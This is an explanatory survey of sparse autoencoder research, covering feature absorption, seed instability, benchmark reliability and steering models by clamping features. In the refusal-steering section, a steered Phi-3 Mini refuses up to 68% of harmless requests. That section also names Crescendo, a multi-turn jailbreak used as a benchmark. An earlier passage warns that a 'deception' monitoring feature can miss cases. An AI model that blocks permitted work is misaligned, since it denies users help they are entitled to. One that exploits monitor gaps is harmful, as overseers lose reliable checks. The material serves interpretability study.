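Chanin and colleagues checked that the "short" feature had taken over this role. Its direction aligned with the "starts with S" direction only about a fifth as much as the general feature's did, but it activated about five times as strongly on "short", so it contributed a similar amount. Switching it off made the model much worse at naming the word's first letter. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the feature, switching it off had no significant effect.

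"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every SAE it tested, including hundreds of published ones, and found it more often in larger and sparser dictionaries. Its count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the general feature doesn't activate at all and one specific feature clearly dominates. No SAE feature identified first letters as well as a simple probe did. Features in sparser SAEs tended to have few false positives but many misses, and features in less sparse SAEs tended to have the reverse.

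Absorption is especially worrying for safety monitoring. A feature labelled "deception" could look correct on every example people inspect and still fail to activate on one kind of deception that has its own feature.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann and colleagues designed Matryoshka SAEs to reduce splitting and absorption. They arrange the features in a fixed order and train several nested dictionaries at once. The first might contain 1,000 features, and the second those same 1,000 plus 3,000 more. Each dictionary must reconstruct the activation using only its own features, and the training loss adds up their errors.

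Suppose the smallest dictionary in the earlier example has a feature for "starts with S" but none for "short". Its squared error on "short" is 1 if the general feature is active, because it misses only the direction for the word itself, and 2 if the general feature is inactive. Absorption still reduces the penalty by about 0.59λ, but it now adds 1 to the error, so it no longer lowers the total loss unless λ is very large.

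In a small artificial test where the true features were known, a standard SAE showed absorption, while a Matryoshka SAE recovered the features almost exactly. On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption than standard ones and fewer features that combined separate concepts, such as "red triangle" in place of "red" and "triangle", but they left slightly more of the variance unexplained. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the nesting does not guarantee the same useful features in every training run.

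### Features that are active too often

Some features are active on so much text that no narrow label could fit them. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) reports that both JumpReLU and TopK SAEs have features active on more than 10% of tokens. Many of these seem uninterpretable. The training objective permits them because it controls only how many features are active on an average token. A feature active on half of all tokens adds as much to that average as fifty features active on 1% each.

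Smith and colleagues changed the penalty for JumpReLU SAEs. If a feature is active on a fraction p of tokens, its new penalty is proportional to

p(1 + p/p₀)

where p₀ is a constant that they choose. With p₀ at 0.1, the feature that is active on half of all tokens costs 0.5 × 6 = 3, and the fifty rarer features together cost only 0.55. This got rid of most high-frequency features with a small increase in reconstruction error.

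Smith and colleagues also point out that average interpretability scores can hide the problem. If a dictionary had a huge number of features for specific pairs of words, and a much smaller number of uninterpretable features that did all the useful reconstruction, its average score would still be excellent. They therefore recommend weighting each feature's score by how often the feature is active.

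Removing high-frequency features may not make a dictionary match the model more closely. Some of these features may represent things present in most text, or parts of a common concept that needs several dimensions. Splitting them into rarer features could raise interpretability scores while making the dictionary less accurate. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this may be happening.

### Different seeds, different features

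An SAE starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the random seed. If features were the model's own units, we would expect SAEs with different seeds to find mostly the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this by training two SAEs, each with about 33,000 features, on the same MLP in Pythia-160M. Both processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

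They paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if the cosine similarity with its partner was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder weights. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) Only 42% of features were shared, compared with 30% for two SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B.

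Comparing SAEs from more seeds reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one of them were missing from all eight others. Many of these unmatched features had clear labels, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a single dictionary misses some interpretable features by chance. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

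In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 features each, and measured how often each feature of one SAE reappeared in the other 95. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. This is more overlap than Paulo and Belrose found, partly because these SAEs had fewer features, which also increased the overlap in Paulo and Belrose's own experiments.

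Stable features contributed more to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to compensate for unstable features being active less often, and this still did much less damage to both. Unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their labels but only 11% of the labels of stable features.

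Taken together, the unstable features covered much the same part of activation space in every run, so they were not simply noise. Different features can cover the same space if, for example, activations are spread evenly around a circle. Three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees then describe the activations exactly as well as three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. No direction in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any direction in the other, so the two dictionaries share no features by the 0.7 standard. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect in artificial data, but they don't claim that it explains every unstable feature in a real model.

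More training reduces the share of unstable features, but after 10 billion tokens about 8% were still unstable and the share was falling only slowly. SAEs with the older L1 penalty had almost no unstable features, but they explained less of the variance: 83%, compared with 89% for TopK SAEs with about the same number of active features.

### Checks against random networks

A feature can have an accurate label even if the language model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 features from each SAE and score the labels.

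In many cases, features from random models scored about as well as those from trained models, especially for the larger models. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave a trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared, so that repeats of the same token no longer shared a vector. Scores then fell to about chance.

The control suggests that the high scores come from features that detect individual words. Even a random network turns each word into a fairly consistent pattern of numbers, which an SAE can learn to detect. A label such as "the word 'bridge'" is then accurate, but it describes the text rather than anything the model has learned.

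Heap and colleagues found that features from random models mostly responded to one or a few specific tokens at every layer, while those from trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of reproducible features fell sharply when they trained SAEs on a random copy of GPT-2, even though many features still had good interpretability scores.

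Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized parts of the SAE and left the trained language model unchanged. They trained SAEs with about 74,000 features on Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three restricted versions. The first had fixed random feature directions. The second could change its directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The third had fixed random encoder weights and learned only its thresholds and feature directions.

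The table gives results for one type of SAE with 160 active features per token. The probing score is how accurately the best single feature detects a concept, such as a person's profession. Guessing would score 0.5. The editing score measures whether editing features can change one fact the model gives about something without changing others. For example, an edit might make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its residents speak French.

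| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random start | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random directions | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Fixed random encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Interpretability scores were also close, at 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the version with directions near their random start. Korznikov and colleagues overstate this when they conclude that the restricted versions "match" fully trained SAEs. The closest score on each measure comes from whichever restricted version did best on it. In 30 comparisons across two models, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better every time on variance explained, 21 times on probing and 20 times on editing.

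The restricted versions are also less random than they sound. Two of them still had freely trained encoders, and interpretability and probing scores depend only on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still have a similarity of up to about 0.6 with almost any concept. The fixed random encoder is a harder test, and only about 30% of its features had interpretability scores above 0.7. Still, the small gaps in probing and editing show that a good score on these tests is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own units.

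Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, most of them rare. They gave each SAE the correct number of features and the correct average number active at once. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well with mostly the wrong features.

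### The reliability of the benchmarks

Researchers often compare SAEs using SAEBench, a standard set of tests that includes the probing and editing tests above. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined six of SAEBench's measures of overall quality. It repeated each test on the same SAE with different random seeds, tracked the scores as SAEs trained, and, where possible, compared the scores with the ground truth on artificial data.

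Chanin recommends that researchers stop using two tests to evaluate SAEs. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether switching off the features for one category, such as a profession, harms a probe for that category more than it harms probes for other categories. At one common setting, repeated scores for the same SAE had a standard deviation of 23% of their average. Spurious correlation removal checks whether switching off features can remove a bias from a probe, such as a profession probe's learned reliance on gender. With 500 features switched off, scores on both tests got worse as the SAEs trained, as if an untrained SAE were better.

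The most reliable test was a version of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of the usual five, with scores that varied by only about 0.2% between repetitions. But similar SAEs were hard to distinguish even with this test. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each, and only seven of 34 scores distinguished the variants with confidence. Four of those seven measured only reconstruction. On many of the other scores, a different variant scored best with each seed.

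These results weaken part of the case for Matryoshka SAEs, because their reported advantages include good scores on targeted concept removal and spurious correlation removal. The results do not affect the evidence that these SAEs reduce absorption, because that evidence comes from a separate measure that Chanin did not examine.

### What each use requires

One reply to all these problems is that features can be informative without being the model's own units. A commenter on Smith and colleagues' post compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which sort data into groups of similar items. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, agreed and said he had always treated them this way. A shop that clusters its customers might get different groups on each run, but if one group is mostly people who returned the same kettle, the shop has still learned that something is wrong with the kettle.

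Smith and colleagues had a similar experience while training a probe to detect harmful requests. One of the features that best separated their harmful and harmless examples seemed to respond to question marks. They checked the data and found that only the harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could have learned to detect questions instead of harm. The feature only had to lead them to this flaw, which they could then confirm in the data. It is unclear whether SAEs are better at finding such flaws than methods that require less compute.

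Other uses of features ask more of the labels:

| Use | What it depends on | Main threats |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting explanations that people then check | Specificity, at least at high strengths | Misleading labels |
| Monitoring for a concept | Specificity and sensitivity | Weak activations, absorption |
| Steering | Influence | Effects that do not fit the label |
| Tracing an output to its causes | Specificity and influence | Absorption, high-frequency features |
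| Removing a concept | Sensitivity and influence | Splitting, absorption |
| Listing everything a model represents | All four claims, and a complete dictionary | Missing concepts, seed dependence |

A feature is useful for steering if raising its strength reliably has the intended effect, even if the model itself doesn't compute with that feature and another SAE would have divided the activations differently. Enumerative safety requires features that the model actually computes with, because it involves claims about everything the model can do. Finding the same feature with many seeds is only limited evidence that the model uses it. Absorption lowers the training loss whatever the seed, so SAEs can reproduce the same distorted feature in every run.

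## Steering a model by turning a feature up or down

Steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs, without further training or changes to the prompt. An SAE provides a large set of directions to try, many with labels, so someone who wants a more cautious or less biased model can look for a suitable feature and turn it up or down.

### How clamping works

The usual method is clamping, which fixes one feature at a chosen strength. Templeton and colleagues did this in four steps:

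1. Run the model up to the SAE's layer and encode the activation, which gives the strength of every feature.
2. Subtract the SAE's reconstruction from the activation to get the reconstruction error.
3. Replace the strength of one feature with the chosen value and decode again.
4. Add the reconstruction error back and let the later layers run on the result.

They repeated this at every token, including the tokens of the user's question. Because only one strength changes, the four steps amount to a single addition:

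x′ = x + (v − f)d

Here f is the feature's current strength, v is the chosen strength and d is the feature's direction.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the activation was (3, 1), and the first feature had direction (0.6, 0.8) and strength 2. Clamping that feature at 10 changes the reconstruction from (2.7, 1.6) to (7.5, 8). Adding back the error of (0.3, −0.6) gives (7.8, 7.4), which equals (3, 1) plus 8 times (0.6, 0.8).

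Because the error is added back, steering can work with a much less complete dictionary than replacing the whole activation would require.

The example also shows why strong steering damages text. The activation's length more than triples, from 3.2 to 10.8, so later layers receive something unlike the activations they processed in training. Many models rescale activations to a standard length before each layer, but this does not solve the problem because the part of the activation at right angles to the feature's direction, which carries other information, still falls from 57% of the total length to 17%.

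Templeton and colleagues usually set a feature to between −10 and 10 times the highest value they had observed for it. An encoder never produces negative values, but researchers can still clamp a feature at a negative value, which pushes the activation in the opposite direction. They generally had to go beyond a feature's natural range to get interesting results, and they suspected this was because several related features are normally active together, while they were changing only one. At around 100 times the highest observed value, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

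Additive steering, a related method, adds the same multiple of the feature's direction whatever the feature's current strength. Clamping at 10, by contrast, adds 8 where the strength is 2 and subtracts 2 where it is 12. Some researchers measure strength in multiples of a feature's maximum and others in raw values, so a strength of 10 in one study may be very different from 10 in another.

### The demonstrations on Claude 3 Sonnet

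In May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk for 24 hours to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with the Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up. In examples from Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model recommends spending ten dollars on driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and writes a love story about a car that longs to cross it. Anthropic called the intervention "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations and contrasted it with prompting and additional training. The change to the activations was precise, but it affected behaviour broadly, making the model bring up the bridge in answer to most questions.

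The demonstration shows that pushing the model's activations in this direction is enough to make the model write about the bridge, but not that the model relies on the feature when it discusses the bridge normally.

Templeton and colleagues tested the code-error feature in both directions. When they clamped it at three times its maximum on a correct Python program, the model predicted an error message. When they clamped it at −5 times its maximum on a program with a misspelled variable, the model predicted the output the program would have produced without the mistake. After a small change to the prompt, the model rewrote the code correctly, although they noted that this result was sensitive to the prompt's details.

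Getting opposite effects from turning the feature up and down is better evidence of its role than a single effect would be, because merely disrupting the model would be unlikely to make it correct a bug. But setting the feature to a large negative strength is different from switching it off, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model needs this feature to notice errors or could use others.

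The addition feature gives the most convincing result, though it is only one feature in one kind of task. It is active on the names of functions that add numbers, including functions that do so only by calling another function. Templeton and colleagues clamped it at five times its maximum while the model processed a program that multiplies 1 by 2. The model output 3, with an explanation that the function returned the sum of its inputs. Clamping the feature therefore changed the operation the model carried out, rather than just making it mention addition. When the model processed a program that does add, the feature was among the ten with the largest estimated effect on the output, which suggests that it also plays a part in ordinary computation.

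Steering can also produce behaviour that a model would normally avoid. With a feature for hatred and slurs set to 20 times its maximum, Claude alternated between writing racist abuse and condemning itself for it. Templeton and colleagues stressed that this does not mean the model would say such things in normal use. Steering can help confirm that a feature contributes to an unwanted behaviour, but the existence of such a feature is little evidence of how often the behaviour occurs.

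### Choosing a feature

The simplest way to find a feature is to give the model a text about the concept and see which features are most active. For the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active features included one for the bridge itself, one for the word "bridge" in several languages and one for famous landmarks. But the most active features often respond to punctuation or grammar, so Templeton and colleagues looked for features that were active on several texts about a concept and inactive on similar texts about something else.

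These methods select features by what activates them, which may differ from how the features affect the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which detect patterns in the text the model reads, from output features, which change what it writes. To tell the two apart, the paper first multiplies a feature's direction by the matrix the model uses to turn its final activation into token predictions. This technique, called the logit lens, gives the 20 tokens the feature would promote most if it acted directly on the output.

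They then compute two scores. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they turn the feature up while the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the listed token that now ranks highest among the model's predictions. They calculate

P = (1 − r/V) × p

where r is the token's rank, V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and p is the token's probability. The output score is P with steering minus P without it. It needs only one or two short runs of the model and no examples of the concept.

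For example, a feature in layer 8 had an input score of 0.82 for forms of the word "primary" and an output score of almost zero. At high strength, it made the model repeat "school", as if "primary" had just appeared in the text. A feature in layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81 for forms of "hair". At a suitable strength, it led the model to describe a girl with messy hair in a crowd, and at a higher strength, the model repeated "hair".

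Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Features in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while features in the last third showed the reverse. Few features scored high on both, and those were often awkward to steer with. For instance, a feature for the word "contact" made the model write "lenses".

Selecting features by output score improved steering. The steered texts contained on average 0.5 to 0.6 words from the feature's list without selection, and 1.1 to 1.4 with only the highest-scoring features. Discarding the same number of features at random did not help. This test favours the method, because both the output score and the measure of success depend on the same list of words.

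A more independent test used AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model scores steered text on how well it expresses the concept, how fluent it is and how relevant it is to the instruction. Arad and colleagues report that scores improved two to three times, but they were comparing their filtered features with AxBench's published scores. In their own runs, filtering raised the average score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31, factors of about 1.9 and 1.2. The filter also discards features without finding replacements, so the higher averages cover fewer concepts.

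Steering with several features may work better than steering with one. Researchers commonly rank features by how closely their activity correlates with a behaviour and use the top few. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several tasks and steering methods, these were not the most effective set. Features whose directions were similar to that of a probe for the behaviour often steered about as well. This fits with feature splitting, since when a dictionary has divided a concept among several features, reproducing the concept's full effect may require all of them.

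### Why an SAE misreads a steering vector

Researchers can also steer without an SAE by adding a steering vector to the model's activations. To make the vector, they collect pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether an answer shows the desired behaviour, and average the differences between each pair's activations. Adding this average often produces the behaviour. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) shows that running the vector through an SAE to see which concepts it contains can give badly misleading results.

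Researchers used 340 pairs of prompts to build a vector in Gemma 2 2B for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. The SAE's strongest feature for this vector had a strength of 95. The same feature had a strength of 89 for a vector of all zeros, which contains no concept. The two vectors shared four of their five strongest features.

This happens because steering vectors lack a large component that ordinary activations have regardless of the text. In this feature's direction, that component is strongly negative, and the SAE's encoder adds a bias of about 86 to cancel it, so the feature is normally close to zero. Subtracting one activation from another to make a steering vector removes the component, but the encoder still adds 86. Making the steering vector longer does not restore the component.

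SAEs also cannot represent a steering vector reducing a concept, because feature strengths are never negative. Among the features active on either kind of corrigibility prompt, 51% were more active on the prompts without the desired behaviour, so the vector should reduce them, but the SAE assigns them a strength of zero. The SAE can also wrongly indicate that the vector adds a different feature, one that points in nearly the opposite direction to the feature being reduced. In one such pair, with a cosine similarity of −0.82, the SAE gave the second feature a positive strength, although that feature was rarely active on either kind of prompt.

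Mayne and colleagues suggest decomposing the two original activations separately and then subtracting their feature strengths. Both inputs are then ordinary activations, and the differences can be negative. But each comparison then includes the reconstruction errors of both activations.

### Effects on unrelated biases

The demonstrations on Claude 3 Sonnet were individual examples. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested the method more systematically on the same model, with 29 features related to social bias and political views. The researchers steered each feature at nine strengths from −20 to 20. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. They measured social bias with BBQ, which tests whether a model's answers follow stereotypes.

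Steering between −5 and 5 had relatively little effect on general ability, but accuracy dropped sharply outside that range. The range was about the same for all 29 features. One of the most promising features within it was labelled "Multiple perspectives and balance". Raising it from 0 to 5 lowered the overall bias score by about 3%, and the age and disability scores by 17% and 7%, without reducing accuracy on BBQ.

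Other features had effects that their labels did not suggest. Raising a feature labelled "Gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10%. An example from Templeton and colleagues suggests why. With this feature turned up, Claude completed a sentence about a nurse with "she" and "her", and explained that nursing had historically been a female profession. The feature is active in discussions of gender bias, and steering the model towards that subject can lead it to repeat the stereotype.

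The same change also raised the age bias score by 13%, although the feature isn't especially active on text about age. On political questions, a feature for anti-abortion views increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, as its label suggests. It also increased the share of anti-immigration answers by 22 points, compared with only 4 for a feature about immigration itself. Anthropic concluded that feature steering might not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes.

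In this study, the researchers estimated each answer's probability from only ten samples, so small differences may be noise. Multiple-choice tests are also weak evidence of the quality of longer text. The researchers also steered the model while it read the question, and steering only while it writes the answer might have fewer side effects.

### The cost of refusing more often

One safety use for steering is making a model refuse harmful requests more often. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried this on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They asked it for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and recorded the features active on at least two tokens of its refusal, which left fewer than 100 candidates. They clamped these features at a strength of 12 in raw units on 250 test questions and chose the one that most consistently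 increased refusals.

The table shows that feature's effect at two strengths. WildGuard contains harmful and harmless requests, many worded to mislead the model. Crescendo is an attack that leads a model towards a harmful answer over several turns of conversation.

| Measure | Unsteered | Clamped at 10 | Clamped at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (WildGuard) | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
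| Successful attacks (Crescendo) | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| Harmless requests refused (WildGuard) | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

Steering made the model refuse more often in general, but no better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Without steering, it refused harmful requests 52 percentage points more often than harmless ones. The gap was 50 points at a steering strength of 10 and 28 points at a strength of 12.

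The loss of general ability is more surprising, because the model never refused a question in the knowledge and mathematics tests. Raising the strength from 10 to 12 increased refusals of harmful requests by about 5 points, but lowered the score on MMLU by 23 points and on GSM8K by 34. On MMLU, where random guessing scores 25%, the model had lost most of its advantage over chance.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that features for refusal may be entangled with the model's general abilities. If so, a better dictionary might separate them. But clamping a feature at every token also moves every activation away from its usual range, as in the two-dimensional example, and this could harm performance whatever the feature represents. If the size of the push is the problem, it would help more to steer only when a request looks harmful.

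### A stress test on Llama 3.1

Nobody outside Anthropic could repeat the Claude experiments directly, because the model and its SAEs are private. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) reports similar experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs for all 32 of its layers. The basic method worked. A coffee feature in layer 18 was active on English, German and Japanese text about coffee. Turning it up changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee, and turning it down removed coffee from a description of a Swedish breakfast. Features for sadness and for hypothetical statements also had the expected effects.

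Other features were much less predictable:

- A tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at strength 1, and to tennis only at strength 2.
- A feature for the health effects of coffee made coffee the favourite drink at strength 5, but tea came first at strength 6, and by strength 8 the grammar was breaking down.
- A feature for pigeons and "airborne topics" changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin at strengths of 2, 5 and 10, and never to a pigeon.
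- A feature labelled "references to coffee" in layer 29 responded to the letters "coff". Turning it down made the model avoid the word "coffin" in a sentence about a funeral and write "casket" instead.

The coffin example is a failure of labelling more than of steering, since the feature affected the same letters that activated it. The problem with labels went beyond this example. More than 150 features across the model had labels that mentioned coffee, and three with the same label had different effects, so a person choosing from a list of labels could not tell which one to use.

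Some of the odd results may be due to chance. Ronge and colleagues fixed the random seed, but their settings still allowed some randomness in word choice. Weak steering can then change which word the model picks, so a switch from baseball to soccer in one text does not show that the tennis feature makes soccer more likely. They also say that they looked for illustrative cases and cannot estimate how common such failures are. They argue that a tool for safety-critical use should not have failures this easy to find.

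They also object to the safe range in Anthropic's bias study, arguing that the model could have kept its MMLU score simply because the features had little effect at those strengths. That is fair if we consider only the MMLU result, but answers on abortion changed by 50 points within the same range, so at least some features had large effects there. The Llama experiments do show that no single range works for every feature. Some features had no visible effect below a strength of 10, while the one for coffee and health had already damaged the text at 8.

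The best layer to steer is also uncertain. Ronge and colleagues recommend middle layers because, in these experiments, early layers gave chaotic results and late layers had little effect. Arad and colleagues found the highest output scores in late layers, but after filtering, their AxBench result was better at layer 20 of 42 than at layer 31. A feature in a late layer can clearly affect the next word and still be less useful for changing a whole passage.

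### Predicting side effects in advance

Testing every candidate feature on many prompts is expensive. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, asked whether simple properties of a feature could identify the troublesome ones beforehand. The study covered 300 features in each of four models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Duan added each feature's direction to the activation at the last token of many texts, and measured two things:

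- Stability is how consistently the push changes the model's predictions. It is the average cosine similarity, ignoring sign, between the change in one text and the average change across all texts.
- Collateral is the number of features in a later layer whose strength changes by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the effect on the model's predictions.

The properties used for prediction included how close a feature's direction is to its neighbours, how often other features are active alongside it, and how strongly its direction affects the output vocabulary. These should help because a small push along a direction d changes a later feature roughly in proportion to the overlap between d and the direction that feature is sensitive to. A direction in a crowded part of the space is likely to overlap with many others.

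In all four models, these properties predicted side effects better than a feature's frequency or typical strength did. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual number of later features disturbed was 0.56 in GPT-2, 0.61 in Pythia, 0.38 in Gemma and 0.63 in Llama. The most useful property was crowding in GPT-2, but the size of the direct effect on the vocabulary in Pythia and Llama.

Duan then used the predictions to choose features and tested them on new texts. In GPT-2, features predicted to do well were more stable than those predicted to do poorly (0.61 compared with 0.54) and had about 13% less collateral. In Pythia, only stability clearly improved. In Llama, only collateral clearly improved, falling by 26%. In Gemma, collateral fell by 4% and stability did not improve. When Duan repeated the Llama test with a dictionary four times as large, the side effects were still partly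 predictable, but choosing features this way helped less reliably.

Even the features with good predictions had an average stability of only 0.17 in Gemma and 0.22 in Llama, the two larger models, so the same push changed the model's predictions very differently from one text to another. The pushes were also small and applied to a single token, whereas practical steering often uses strong pushes at every token. In GPT-2, the advantage in collateral already weakened when Duan doubled the strength. The measure of collateral also relies on a second SAE, so it misses any disturbance in the part of the later activation that this SAE does not explain.

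## Feature steering compared with prompts, training and simpler directions

Someone who only wants to change how a model behaves can ask for the change in a prompt, train the model a little further, or build a steering vector from a small set of examples. These are all easier than training an SAE, which can take billions of activations, so steering with SAE features is only worth the effort if it works better or does something they can't. In AxBench, the best-known comparison, it worked worse than all three. Later studies narrowed the gap by choosing features more carefully, but prompting still works best.

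### The alternatives

A prompt is a written instruction to the model, such as "mention baseball in every answer". It needs no training or examples.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a light form of fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the desired behaviour. It freezes the model's original weights. For each weight matrix it adjusts, it trains two much smaller matrices and adds their product to the original. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has about 16.8 million entries, but LoRA could adjust it by training a 4,096 by 8 matrix and an 8 by 4,096 matrix, which have 65,536 entries in total.

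Difference-of-means steering subtracts the average activation on texts without a concept from the average on texts with it. It works like the steering vectors in the previous section, but the texts do not have to come in matched pairs. If two texts about baseball give activations of (4, 1) and (2, 3), and two texts about other subjects give (1, 2) and (1, 0), the averages are (3, 2) and (1, 1), and the steering vector is (2, 1).

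### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at two layers in each. For each layer, it used 500 concepts sampled from the published labels of Gemma Scope features. The supervised methods had 144 training examples per concept. These consisted of answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote to include the concept and, for contrast, the Gemma model's ordinary answers.

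Each method then had to work the concept into answers to ordinary instructions that did not mention it. For methods that push along a direction, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths, chose the best one for each concept on five instructions, and reported the score on five others. A language model rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 on three things: how well it included the concept (C), how well it followed the instruction (I) and how fluent it was (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

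score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. A rating of 0 on any of the three makes the overall score 0, so a method gets no credit for fluent text that ignores the concept or for repeating the concept endlessly.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
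| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction) | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by label | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled data | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.157 |
| Probe direction | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.098 |

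An answer with no zero ratings scores at least 1, so an average of 0.165 means that at least 83% of the answers steered with SAE features failed completely on at least one of the concept, the instruction and fluency. The corresponding minimum is 38% for LoRA and 11% for prompts.

SAEs performed much closer to difference of means than to the leading methods. When Wu and colleagues compared methods concept by concept and counted ties as half a win, difference of means beat the SAE feature 59% of the time. LoRA beat it 83% of the time, and prompting beat it 95% of the time. Prompting improved greatly with the larger model, while LoRA and SAE features did not.

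ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, adds a multiple of one direction to the activations, as SAE steering does, but it trains that direction to detect the concept and to make the model more likely to write the example answers. At layer 20 of the 9B model, it scored slightly higher than LoRA, so using a single direction doesn't in itself explain the low SAE scores. A direction that steers well existed for many of these concepts, but the SAE feature with the matching label usually wasn't it.

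Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to search each dictionary for the feature whose activity best separated texts with the concept from texts without it. Steering with that feature worked slightly worse than steering with the feature that had supplied the label. Probe directions, which were trained for the same kind of separation, did even worse. These results fit Arad and colleagues' distinction between features that detect a concept and features that make the model write about it.

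AxBench favours SAEs in one respect, because every concept on the list came from an SAE label and so had at least a feature that nominally matched it. A user's concept might have none. But Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels were often poor. The automatic process that produced them tends to describe individual words and miss more abstract patterns, so some of the low scores reflect bad labels on features that might steer well towards something else.

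Absolute scores also vary between studies. Arad and colleagues' filtered features scored close to LoRA at layer 20 of the 9B model, but the two scores are not directly comparable, because the study's unfiltered features also scored higher than AxBench's (0.293 compared with 0.191).

### A supervised way to choose features

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underrated SAEs because of how it chose and labelled their features. They replaced the automatic labels with tags that people had put on their own posts on 11 Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, which covered subjects from cooking to law. For example, someone asking about a baseball rule might tag the post "baseball".

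For every post, they measured the share of tokens on which each feature was active. If the share exceeded a threshold, they counted the feature as predicting the tag. They scored each feature-tag pair on how often its predictions were right, penalising false alarms heavily, as if each tag applied to only one post in a thousand. They then dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with a very low output score on Arad and colleagues' measure, and kept the 50 best pairs.

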